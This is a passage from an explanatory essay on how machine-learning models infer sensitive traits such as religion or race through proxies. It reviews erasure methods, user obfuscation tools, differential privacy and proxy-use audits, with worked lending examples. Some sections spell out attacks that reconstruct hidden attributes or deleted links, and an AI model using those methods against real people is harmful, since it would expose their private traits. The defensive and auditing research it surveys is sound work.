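| After nullspace projection | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Original, Belrose and colleagues | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But most of the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations.

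The guarantee is also narrower than "no linear classifier can detect the trait" suggests. It is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it covers the errors that classifiers are normally trained to minimize, not every possible cutoff. It also does not apply to nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example, members of a congregation visit one café on weekdays and another on weekends, while other people do the reverse. If the two cafés are coded as 1 and −1, and weekdays and weekends likewise, members' visits are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and other people's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). When all four kinds of visit are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a nonlinear classifier can multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for every member and −1 for everyone else.

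### Erased overall, readable within groups

The return of the gender gap is less surprising given that LEACE equalizes women and men as a whole, while the gap is between female nurses and male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two kinds of protection conflict whenever the trait is associated with the task.

Suppose 50 percent of a congregation's members fall behind on a loan payment, compared with 30 percent of other applicants. A lender's score averages 1 for people who fall behind and 0 for people who don't, whatever their religion. Members then average 0.5 and others 0.3, so LEACE has to close a gap of 0.2. The only way to do this and still separate late payers from punctual ones as well as before is to lower every member's score by 0.2 relative to other people's. Members then score lower than others among both late and punctual payers. Anyone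 who knows who paid late can use the score to infer religion, which the original averages did not allow.

A study by He and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays, which hospitals can share as representations instead of images. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of about 0.89, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can make that inference however the representation is changed.

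After LEACE, an attack that used only the representation was worse at detecting the tube than a guess from the diagnosis, so the data would have passed a common privacy audit. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, this kind of leakage remained with all four image models that He and colleagues tried.

Their alternative equalizes the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the task performance lost under LEACE, while leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed close to the level under LEACE. However, the representation still contains whatever information the diagnosis gives about the tube. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea on the biographies, training each round's gender classifier on people in a single profession.

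### Nonlinear attackers

If a representation is statistically independent of the trait, no classifier, linear or not, can use it to predict the trait better than chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to approach independence using a measure of whether any smooth function of the representation correlates with the trait. If the family of functions is rich enough, a value of zero means independence. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce this measure while keeping information about the task. It then rearranges the encoder's output to make the task information easier to find, and repeats both steps.

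On three text datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still recover race or gender after the best earlier erasure methods were applied, with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator, a newer method, reduced their accuracy to about chance. On the two datasets of tweets, it lowered task accuracy only a little when given task labels, and more without them. Task accuracy also fell more when the data were skewed, for example when most of the happy tweets came from one racial group.

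This is strong evidence of protection against the classifiers that Akbari and colleagues tried, but a finite sample can't rule out that a better classifier would recover the trait. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the method's designers know in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the trait could be present in encrypted form, where neither the eraser nor an ordinary probe would find it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also calls the general problem largely open.

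In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai and Ravfogel (2026) use a model that compresses each representation into a code and then rebuilds the original from the code and the trait together. They prove that no classifier can recover the trait from the code if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the trait in the whole population. In practice, engineers can only approximate both conditions, and they have to check independence on a sample.

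### Networks bring the trait back

Message passing in a graph neural network brings in information from neighbors, so erasing a trait from each person's own features isn't enough. Anna's number started at 0, so there was nothing to erase, but it rose to about 0.14 after two rounds. Even if her lender deletes every customer's starting number, the congregation may still be in the network as a payee with a recognizable description. In that case, the first round passes its features to the customers who pay it, the second to their piano teacher, and the third to Anna.

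Weak traces of a trait that remain after erasure can also add up across neighbors who share it, just as weak proxies do within one person's record. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a related effect, in which features that looked innocuous became more closely correlated with the trait after message passing.

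Erasing the trait after message passing is therefore safer. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, put a filter on the finished representations and trained it against an adversary. They used a separate filter for each trait, and a system can combine the filters, so one user could hide gender and another both gender and age. On the MovieLens film ratings, filtering reduced the AUC for predicting gender from about 0.7 to nearly 0.5, but predictions of users' ratings became less accurate.

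That method requires trait labels for the people in its training data. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) presents FairGNN, which is designed for networks where only a few people have disclosed the trait. One graph neural network first estimates the trait for everyone else. A second network learns the task while training against an adversary, with an added penalty when its predictions correlate with the estimated trait. On Pokec, the Slovak social network, the trait was a user's region and the task was to predict field of work. FairGNN cut the difference between regions in the rate of positive predictions from about ten percentage points to about one, and accuracy stayed near 70 percent.

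This shows that the decisions became more equal, but not how much a new classifier could still learn about region from the representations. Both systems rely on adversaries, so Elazar and Goldberg's warning applies to them. FairGNN also begins by inferring the trait it is supposed to protect, which a ban on inference would forbid.

Even perfect erasure protects only against someone who sees the representations but not the network. Anyone who has the list of friendships can train a classifier such as LINK on that list instead.

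### Unlearning traits in recommender systems

A recommender system usually learns a representation of each user from the films, songs or products that person has chosen. Even if the system never receives anyone's gender, the representation can reveal it, as the components computed from Facebook Likes did. Removing such a trait is called *attribute unlearning*, a slightly misleading name because the system has no record of the trait to delete.

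Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, added an adversary to a recommender that learns by reconstructing users' histories. On film and music data, this made it much harder for separately trained attackers to identify users' gender, and the recommendations became only slightly worse.

A company may not want to retrain a system it already uses. For this case, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, adjust the finished user representations to reduce

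difference between groups + penalty for changing the model

One version of the first term compares individual users, and another compares the distributions of, say, women's and men's representations. The second term keeps the recommendations from getting much worse.

Neither method removes the trait from the histories, which the company normally keeps and could use to train a new classifier. The recommendations can also reveal the trait. If a system still recommends different films to women and men because their past choices differ, someone who sees only a user's recommendations can use them to guess the user's gender.

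### Costs that no method can avoid

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from imperfect methods, but some is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a model's predictions are independent of group membership, then

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between their base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. In the congregation example, 50 percent of members and 30 percent of other applicants fall behind on a payment. Independence requires the lender to flag the same share of both groups. If it flags 40 percent of each group, it must miss at least 10 percent of the members and wrongly flag at least 10 percent of the others. If it flags 30 percent, it could be right about all the others but must miss 20 percent of the members. Whatever share it chooses,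 the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, even with more data or a better model.

An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how much of the drop in performance this explains. They predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of happy tweets from writers of African American English, with the proportions reversed for sad tweets. The last column gives the bound, assuming that the test data had the same proportions.

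| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after | Highest possible if predictions are independent of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 70% |

In the last row, no model whose predictions are independent of race can reach the original accuracy of 84 percent. In the third row, the limit for such a model is 80 percent, but the method reached only 66, so the method itself caused almost all of the loss in accuracy. Its predictions still weren't fully independent of race.

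The bound imposes no limit when the base rates are equal. It also doesn't apply to the approach of He and colleagues, which lets predictions differ between groups to the extent that the outcomes do.

*Impossibility Results for Fair Representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company can't, in general, clean a representation once and then let others use it fairly for any purpose. A representation that gives two groups equal rates of positive predictions among today's applicants may fail to do so when the mix of applicants changes. The problem is worse for a standard of equal error rates, because those rates depend on which outcome the model is predicting. Except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee this standard for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions for both. For example, a representation that gives members and others equal error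 rates when the lender predicts late payment may give them unequal error rates when it predicts who will respond to an advertisement.

### When fairness helps an attacker

Equalizing a model's decisions across groups can even expose the trait. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, imagine an attacker who has the model's training data except the column with the sensitive trait. The attacker guesses the missing column with an ordinary classifier, then improves this guess using the fact that the model approves both groups at the same rate.

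Suppose the model approves 40 of 100 people. The attacker guesses that 50 of the 100 belong to group A and 50 to group B, which gives A 8 approvals and B 32. If the true approval rates are equal, some of these guesses must be wrong. The attacker changes as few guesses as possible to make the rates equal, starting with the least certain. Moving 20 approved people from B to A gives 28 approvals out of 70 in A and 12 out of 30 in B, both 40 percent.

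On census records from Texas, this correction raised the accuracy of guesses about whether people were white from 69.0 to 75.6 percent. On two other datasets, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for gender and 1.3 points for age. Stricter fairness constraints revealed more about the trait. Keeping the constraint secret lowered accuracy on the Texas data only to 74.3 percent, because the attacker could estimate the constraint from the model's behavior on other people.

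The attack needs nearly complete records, so insiders and people with leaked data are a greater danger than strangers. It affects people in the training data, not new applicants. But it works even if the model never uses the trait to make decisions, because the decisions carry information about the groups they were adjusted to treat equally.

### Where erasure can work

Erasure is most likely to work when there is one named trait, a known task and a specified class of attacker. Anna's lender comes close to this, since it wants to remove religion from a model that predicts repayment. If the model's last step is a linear score, LEACE can give members and other applicants the same average score in the data used to fit the eraser. The lender would still have to test the result on new applicants and decide whether to equalize average scores across all applicants or only among those with the same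 repayment record. It would also need some applicants' religion to fit the eraser, which it may not ask for.

A company that sells general-purpose representations is much less able to prevent its customers from inferring sensitive traits. They may use the representations for tasks the company hasn't foreseen, look for traits it didn't think to erase, and train any classifier they like.

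## Can users or data holders hide the signal?

Erasure happens inside a model, so people have to trust the company that runs it. They can instead try to change the data before it reaches a model, by hiding some of it or adding misleading items. An organization that publishes data can do the same for everyone in the data.

### Hiding Likes

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) measured how many Likes a Facebook user would have to hide to avoid a prediction. They rebuilt the models of Kosinski and colleagues with data on 164,883 Americans, and assumed that an advertiser targets the 10% of users with the highest scores for a trait. Each Like has a weight, and a user's score is the sum of those weights. To hide the fewest Likes, a user would therefore start with the one that has the largest weight,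 then hide the next largest, until the score falls below the cutoff.

On average over 23 traits, users had to hide only 7.5 Likes, or 2 to 3 percent of their total, to escape a label. People who had the trait had to hide 9.9, and people the model had mislabeled had to hide 5.6. The gap was widest for religion, where Muslims had to hide about 28 Likes to escape the label "Muslim" and mislabeled non-Muslims about three. This is probably because many of a Muslim user's Likes point to the trait, while a mislabeled user has only a few misleading ones.

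These figures make hiding look easier than it is, because a user counts as hidden as soon as they drop out of the top tenth. Someone just below that cutoff is still much more likely than average to have the trait, and an advertiser with a slightly larger budget would target them again.

The company can also choose a model that makes hiding harder. With naive Bayes, the average number of Likes a user had to hide rose from 7.5 to about 51, and to 321 for users labeled female. Naive Bayes counts related Likes several times over, as it did with Robin's four friends. A longer version of the paper, by Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015), puts the average at 57 and reports that naive Bayes had an AUC only about 5 percent lower, excluding gender prediction. A company could therefore offer users a "hide" button and make it nearly useless with little loss in predictive performance.

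In both versions the model stays fixed while people hide their Likes, so neither tests what would happen if the company retrained it without the hidden Likes. The effect of retraining would depend on how many people had hidden the same ones. A few people would barely change the weights. If most members of a congregation hid their choir's page, the page would lose its value as a proxy, but training could give more weight to the bakery they also like, and they would then have to hide that too.

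Hiding Likes also becomes less effective as users add new ones. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) simulated this by removing a random half of each user's Likes. They hid enough of the remaining Likes to take each targeted user out of the top 5 percent, then gradually restored the removed Likes as if they were new. Among users targeted as male, 57.6 percent were still hidden after adding 10 percent new Likes, and 21.5 percent after their Likes had doubled.

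Hiding broader categories protected users for much longer. Goethals and colleagues sorted pages into 50 topics according to who liked them. A user who needed to hide one page hid every page in its topic, including any they liked later. With this method, 86.6 percent of the users targeted as male stayed hidden after their Likes doubled.

In one example, a user called John was no longer classified as Republican after hiding "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", but was classified that way again once he had 175 Likes. Hiding the two topics those pages belonged to, roughly right-wing politics and Christianity, prevented this, but left 149 Likes for personalizing what he saw, compared with 173 when he hid only the two pages. In general, hiding topics reduced the accuracy of personality predictions more than hiding single pages did, though accuracy mostly fell only slightly. The data had no dates,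 so the simulation assumes that people's tastes stay the same.

A filter that hides future Likes needs the platform's cooperation. *Sensitive attribute prediction for social networks users* (Abid, Imine and Rusinowitch, 2018) describes a tool that works without it. It collects public data from the network around a Facebook user, predicts what the user has hidden, and lists the public items that most influenced the prediction. The user can then change those items, but Facebook's own model may rely on other items.

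People can hide friendships too. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (2019) tested simple rules for concealing a relationship from programs that guess undisclosed ties. Finding the best set of changes is computationally intractable, but the simple rules worked well in practice. Unfriending carefully chosen people worked better than adding new friends, so the more effective defense requires giving up some existing connections.

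### Adding misleading data

Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, describe software that alters a user's public data, such as app ratings or Likes, to mislead a classifier. It could run as a browser extension, and it doesn't need to know the user's true trait. It works in two steps:

1. For each possible value of the trait, it finds a small set of changes that would make its own classifier predict that value.
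2. It picks one of the values at random and makes the corresponding changes.

The software chooses the probabilities in the second step to be as close as possible to a target, such as each value's share of the population, subject to

Σ q_i · n_i ≤ β

where q_i is the probability of picking value i, n_i is the number of changes that value requires, and β is the average number of changes the user will accept.

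Suppose 20 percent of people belong to a congregation, and the classifier labels Anna a member based on her Likes. Four changes would make it label her a nonmember. If she accepts an average of 3.2 changes, the software can make all four 80 percent of the time, and the resulting label reveals nothing about her beyond the base rate. If she accepts an average of two, it can make all four only half the time.

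Jia and Gong tested this on 16,238 people who had rated apps on Google Play. The trait was which of 25 cities a person lived in or used to live in. Ordinary classifiers predicted the right city 39 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for always guessing the most common city. After an average of three or four changes to each person's ratings, several attacks did no better than that guess. That is a large change for the average person, who had rated only 23 apps.

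The method's success depends on how closely the attacker's classifier resembles the one the software uses. Changes designed to fool one classifier often fool another because both have learned the same patterns. Even when the two classifiers were of different types and were trained on data from entirely different users, the attacker's accuracy stayed below 15 percent. Jia and Gong also tested attackers who knew about the defense. The one who tried to filter out the false ratings resisted it best, but filtering lowered that attacker's accuracy to 27 percent even on unaltered data.

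None of these defenses guarantees protection against a better attacker. Methods that would protect against the best possible attacker exist in theory, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of items. Jia and Gong acknowledge that better ways to detect the noise may exist, and that their method covers only a single release of data. An attacker who watched a profile over time could learn more. People who rewrite their posts face the same uncertainty because, in Yan and colleagues' model of the problem, users can change their own text but not the attacker's model or prompt.

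### Deleting edges from a published network

Researchers and companies often publish networks with the sensitive edges removed. In a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as labeled edges, an edge can record a trait itself, such as "Anna – belongs to – congregation". Deleting every edge of that kind is much like deleting the religion column from a table.

*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can restore such edges in a standard dataset of 14,541 people, films and other things. The main example is each film's genre. The attack works without names, using simple features of each pair, such as how many edges the film and the genre have and how many neighbors they share.

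In the easier test, the attacker had candidate pairs and the true answers for some of them, and achieved an AUC of 0.999 on the others. In the harder test, the attacker knew the genres of about 70 percent of the films and had to work out which pairs to consider. The attack ranked a correct genre first for 74 percent of the other films.

The attack's success rate ranged from 43 percent for films in the least common genres to 92 percent for those in the most common. Part of that difference may arise because common genres are easier to guess, since the paper compares the attack with random guessing and not with always naming the most popular genre. For another relation, with only 122 edges in the dataset, the attack got none of three test cases right. The attack therefore can't always recover a deleted trait, and the study doesn't test religion or health.

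Deleted friendships leave traces in the rest of the network too, and an attacker may not need examples of them to train on. In *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid a random tenth of the connections in six networks. On the music service LastFM, two users whose friendship was hidden were still 2.5 steps apart on average, compared with 5.6 for users who weren't friends. The attacker in the paper sees only the published network. It learns what the network looks like around connected pairs, then searches for unconnected pairs with similar surroundings.

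To prevent this, Wu and colleagues train a program to edit the network so as to reduce

simulated attacker's success + α × difference from the original network

where a smaller α favors privacy over usefulness. They regularly retrain the simulated attacker from scratch, so the program can't succeed merely by outpacing an adversary that is still learning, as Elazar and Goldberg's encoder apparently did.

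On Cora, a network of citations between research papers, the edits reduced the AUC of most of the eight attacks to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Models trained on the edited network could still predict other missing citations with an AUC of 0.81. Deleting more citations did not give the strongest protection, so the program also had to add false ones. The test may not represent real secrets, however, because people don't choose at random which friendships to hide.

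Protecting friendships is also different from protecting traits. One of the paper's measures of usefulness is how well a model can predict each node's label in the edited network. The label is the user's home country for LastFM, the user's gender for the music service Deezer, and liberal or conservative for a network of political blogs. A defense scores well on this measure if it hides who knows whom while leaving these traits easy to infer.

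### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee about a procedure that adds randomness to what it publishes. A procedure has this property if, for every possible output and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

P(output | D) ≤ e^ε · P(output | D′)

The number ε limits how much one record can affect the result. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any output by at most about 10 percent. Unlike AttriGuard's protection, this guarantee doesn't depend on what classifier the attacker uses or what else the attacker knows.

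In a table, a record is usually one person's row. In a network, the publisher has to decide what counts as one record:

- *Edge-level* privacy protects a single friendship. The two datasets differ in one edge.
- *Person-level* privacy, usually called node-level, protects someone's presence in the network. The two datasets differ in one person and all of that person's edges.

Hiding everything about one person can require far more noise than hiding one friendship. Suppose a network has 10,000 people and 50,000 friendships, and its owner wants to publish the number of friendships with an ε of 0.5. The standard method adds random noise whose typical size is the largest change one record could make, divided by ε. One friendship changes the total by 1, so friendship-level privacy needs noise of about 2. One person could be friends with all 9,999 others, so person-level privacy needs noise of about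 20,000. Capping the number of friends counted for each person reduces the noise but distorts the data.

Edge-level privacy is much weaker for someone with many friends. If ε is 0.41, one friendship can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.5. For 25 friendships together, the limit is 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000, which guarantees almost no protection.

Publishing a whole network is harder than publishing a total. For comparison, Wu and colleagues used an edge-level method that randomly flips entries in the table of who is connected to whom. The LastFM network has 27,806 friendships among about 29 million possible pairs. Flipping each pair with probability 0.4 would add about 11.6 million false friendships, and only about one in 700 published friendships would be real.

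### Why it doesn't stop inference

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explains its limits with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes may raise his premium because of the study. The harm to him would have occurred even if he had not taken part, since its conclusion would have been the same. Differential privacy guarantees only that his own record makes little difference to the study's results.

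The same applies to proxies. Suppose 10,000 people take a survey, and 2,000 of them belong to a certain congregation. Of those members, 1,200 pay a particular piano teacher, and so do 400 of the other 8,000 people. The researchers publish these counts with an ε of 0.1, which typically changes each count by about 10. Anyone can still see that around 75 percent of the teacher's customers are members. Someone who knows that Anna pays the teacher can therefore estimate a 75 percent chance that she is a member, whether or not she took part in the survey.

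*Personal Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2011) showed that naive Bayes classifiers built from differentially private data could accurately infer people's private attributes. These classifiers need little more than co-occurrence counts. A procedure that prevented such inferences would also prevent researchers from learning that smoking causes cancer.

Noise can even fail to hide a trait that a group of friends share. Suppose a platform asks its users whether they belong to the congregation, and each user's phone flips the answer with probability 0.4 before sending it. A member's phone reports "yes" with probability 0.6 and a nonmember's with probability 0.4, so

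ε = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A single report reveals little. If 20 percent of people are members, a "yes" raises the probability that its sender is a member only to 27 percent. But if 25 friends are all members or all nonmembers, the majority of their reports is right about 85 percent of the time, as with the 25 weak proxies in the earlier example. With 101 such friends, the figure is about 98 percent. A model can then link Maria, who has no account and sent no report, to the trait through her friends.

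The guarantee still holds here, because each friend's own answer makes little difference. To protect all 25 friends together with an ε of 0.41, each phone would have to flip its answer with probability 0.496. The majority would then be right only about 52 percent of the time, but the reports would be useless for almost anything else. With 10,000 reports, the platform's estimate of the share of members would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points at the original noise level and by over 60 points at the higher one.

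Differential privacy is also an inefficient way to hide one particular trait, because it protects everything in a record. Jia and Gong tested a version that adds noise to each user's data before release, and it needed much more noise than AttriGuard to reduce an attacker's accuracy by the same amount.

### Who acts and who pays

| Defense | Who must act | What is lost | What others' disclosures can still do |
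|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding Likes | The user, usually with the platform's help | Some personalization | Teach a model what the remaining Likes mean |
| Adding misleading data | The user, with software | Accurate ratings and recommendations | Help an attacker train a better classifier |
| Editing a network | The publisher | Accuracy in later research | Reveal a deleted friendship from the other side |
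| Edge-level differential privacy | The publisher | Some accuracy for totals, far more for whole networks | Reveal a trait through many ties together |
| Person-level differential privacy | The publisher | Much more accuracy | Reveal patterns that apply to people outside the data |

Hiding works better when many people do it, but they have to coordinate. In Zheleva and Getoor's simulation, avoiding groups that reveal a trait protected Flickr users only because everyone with a private profile did it at once. Hiding a friendship also takes cooperation, since it remains public if either friend's list shows it.

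Editing a network or adding noise before publication protects people, including those like Maria, without any effort from them. But it protects them only from outsiders, because the company still has the original data. Adding noise on each user's phone also limits what the company learns, but it works only where the company can use inaccurate data. A platform that wants to know roughly how many users like a page can accept random errors, while a bank has to record exactly whom Anna paid. If she gives her lender access to those records, she can't add false payees, and a lender that needs to see all her spending may not let her hide her payments to the piano teacher.

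## How can a model be tested for reliance on a trait it was never given?

Anna's lender has no record of her religion, so an auditor can't change that entry and see whether her score changes. The auditor has to find something in the model that stands in for religion, and then show that it affects the decision.

### A trait can be present but unused

A probe can show that a model encodes a trait, but not that the trait affects its output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied how a language model responds to two signs of gender in a message: the name signed at the end and wording more typical of women or of men. Probes identified the gender of the name with up to 71.7 percent accuracy and the type of wording with up to 98.8 percent. The wording influenced the model's output but the name had no effect, so an auditor who relied on probes alone would have wrongly reported the name as an influence.

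*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found the clearest causal effect for the kind of identity that its language model represented least faithfully. This counts against the idea, which the previous result might suggest, that models use whatever they represent best. The evidence is weak, though, since only one of 12 tests held up after correction for multiple testing.

A probe's failure to detect a trait doesn't prove that the model ignores it, either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who tests the same model twice for gender information. On a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, her probe has an AUC of 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences that mention demographic attributes even less often, the AUC is 0.55, which she couldn't distinguish from chance.

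*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues for whether a model uses a trait. They find the trait's direction with a probe, remove it, and measure how much the model's performance changes. Nullspace projection uses the same kind of removal, but to prevent reliance on the trait rather than detect it. The test can give a false positive if the removed direction also carries other information the model needs, and a false negative if the model uses a nonlinear trace of the trait.

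*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) swaps information instead of deleting it. In a simulated admissions task, the researchers look for a part of the model's representation that, when replaced with the corresponding part from another applicant, changes the decision as if only the applicant's race had changed. Finding such a part is much better evidence that the model uses race than a probe result, but the search needs examples in which the applicants' race is known.

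### Proxy use in a small decision tree

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) turn the definition of proxy use from their work on privacy into a test for discrimination. They break a model into parts and look for one whose association with the trait and influence on the decision each exceed a threshold.

If X is the part's output and Z is the trait, they define

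association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X,Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty remaining about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Datta and colleagues measure prediction in both directions because almost any trait can be predicted from enough inputs combined, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model.

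Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the part's output for one random person is replaced by its output for another.

Suppose the lender uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions that ends in a decision:

1. If the applicant earns at least $40,000, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant pays the piano teacher, refuse.
3. Otherwise, refuse if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and approve if not.

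Of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to the congregation. The teacher's customers include 120 of these members and 40 other people. Half of all applicants earn less than $40,000, and a quarter have missed a payment. These two facts are unrelated to each other, to religion and to being the teacher's customer.

In about 27 percent of random pairs of applicants, one pays the teacher and the other doesn't. Swapping their answers changes the decision about an applicant only if that applicant has a low income and no missed payment, so the influence of the second condition is 0.27 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.10. The table gives the results for each part.

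| Part of the tree | Association with religion | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Earns at least $40,000 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Pays the piano teacher | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Missed a payment | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second and third conditions together | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Whole tree | 0.02 | 0.30 |

With thresholds of 0.1 for association and 0.05 for influence, the detection step flags only the condition about the teacher. The method provides no basis for choosing these thresholds.

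A person then has to decide whether this use is acceptable. If it isn't, the repair step tries replacing the flagged condition, or something in the branches below it, with a constant. It picks the replacement that keeps the model most accurate while bringing the association or the influence down to its threshold.

One option is to treat everyone as if they did not pay the teacher. This affects the 60 customers with low incomes but no missed payments, whom the tree would now approve. If 32 of the 60 default, refusing them is right 32 times and approving them 28 times, so this option loses four correct predictions. Another option is to approve all of the teacher's low-income customers. That lowers the influence to 0.03, but it also approves 20 people with missed payments. If 15 of them default, this option loses 14 correct predictions in total. The method would choose the first option, after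 which the tree refuses 12.5 percent of members and the same percentage of others.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on a standard dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a prediction of high income as an approved loan. They had removed gender, but the tree's first condition concerned relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". The repair left this condition in place and replaced a condition about education further down, which reduced the influence of relationship status. A repaired model can therefore still contain a proxy, but the proxy has less effect on its decisions.

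### What the test takes for granted

The method needs the model and the data used to build it, and the validation data must include the trait. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based purely on what a model computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, so their definition depends on how the program is written. The method therefore assumes a cooperative operator, because a dishonest lender could rewrite its program so that no single part looks like a proxy.

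Redundant encoding makes the test harder even when the lender is honest. When a score is a sum of terms, the method can treat any group of terms as one part, but 25 payees form more than 33 million groups. The method can also miss a proxy spread over many separate expressions that each have little influence. Datta and colleagues tested decision trees and other fairly simple models, and left deep learning to future work. The test therefore works best on models like the small tree, and much less well on a model that turns hundreds of payees into a list of unlabeled numbers.

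### Three tests of the same lender

An outcome test compares a model's decisions between groups without examining how the model makes them. Before the repair, the tree refuses 35 percent of members and about 14 percent of others. The gap is large, but the test doesn't show what causes it.

Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, argue that tests based only on such statistics can't settle whether a model is fair, because different causes can produce the same numbers. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Someone then marks certain variables on the paths from the trait to the decision in one of two ways:

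- A *resolving variable* is one whose influence is acceptable, even though the trait affects it. Unresolved discrimination exists if a path from the trait to the decision avoids all such variables.
- A *proxy* is one that should not affect the decision. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of whether someone plays Candy Crush, in a model that uses the game only to guess a person's sex.

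A model has no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(decision | do(P = p)) = P(decision | do(P = p′))

As before, "do" means setting the value by intervention.

Now suppose the payments to the piano teacher also have a legitimate use, because people with low incomes who pay for lessons have less money left for repayments. The outcome test still finds the same gap. Datta and colleagues' method still detects proxy use, and a person must decide whether the cost of lessons excuses it. The result of the causal test depends on how someone marks the payments. The model passes if they are marked as resolving, but it fails if they are marked as a proxy, because the tree would refuse 50 percent of applicants if everyone paid the teacher and 12.5 percent if nobody did.

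A different tree can reverse some of these results. Suppose half of the applicants in each group have a credit record. For these applicants, lesson fees count as a burden, so the tree refuses those who pay the teacher and approves the rest. For applicants without a record, regular payments count as evidence of reliability, so the tree does the opposite.

| Test | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
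| Outcomes: members and others refused | 35% and 14% | 50% and 50% |
| Causal, payments marked as resolving | Passes | Passes |
| Causal, payments marked as a proxy | Fails | Passes |
| Proxy use: association and influence | 0.18 and 0.10 | 0.18 and 0.27 |

Only the test for proxy use flags the second tree, which, among people with credit records, refuses 60 percent of members and 5 percent of non-members. The outcome test would also find this difference if the auditor thought to examine people with credit records separately. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper and published its reviews, asked whether averaging in the causal criterion could similarly hide discrimination against people with particular features. The referee also objected that a proxy such as a name is only one of the paths by which gender affects employment.

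Someone has to judge whether lesson fees are a legitimate reason, because no formula can decide it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a later account of the causal approach, treats marking the variables as a deliberate judgment about each case. But the lender can check its own explanation. If only the cost of lessons matters, adding who receives the money shouldn't improve the predictions of a model that already includes each applicant's total regular spending. If payments to this particular teacher still improve the predictions, cost isn't the whole reason.

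### Estimating a trait that nobody recorded

To use any of these tests on its own applicants, the lender needs to know who belongs to the congregation, at least for a sample, but the input ban stops it from asking.

For race, American companies often estimate what they haven't asked. *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which Meta uses in its Variance Reduction System, combines a surname with an address:

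P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighborhood. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated.

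BISG's errors fall mostly on people who don't fit the pattern, such as Black residents of mostly white suburbs. If those residents are richer than other Black applicants, counting them as white can exaggerate the gap in approvals. BISG can't estimate Anna's religion, because the American census doesn't ask about it.

When the errors have nothing to do with the decision, they make a gap look smaller. For two groups A and B,

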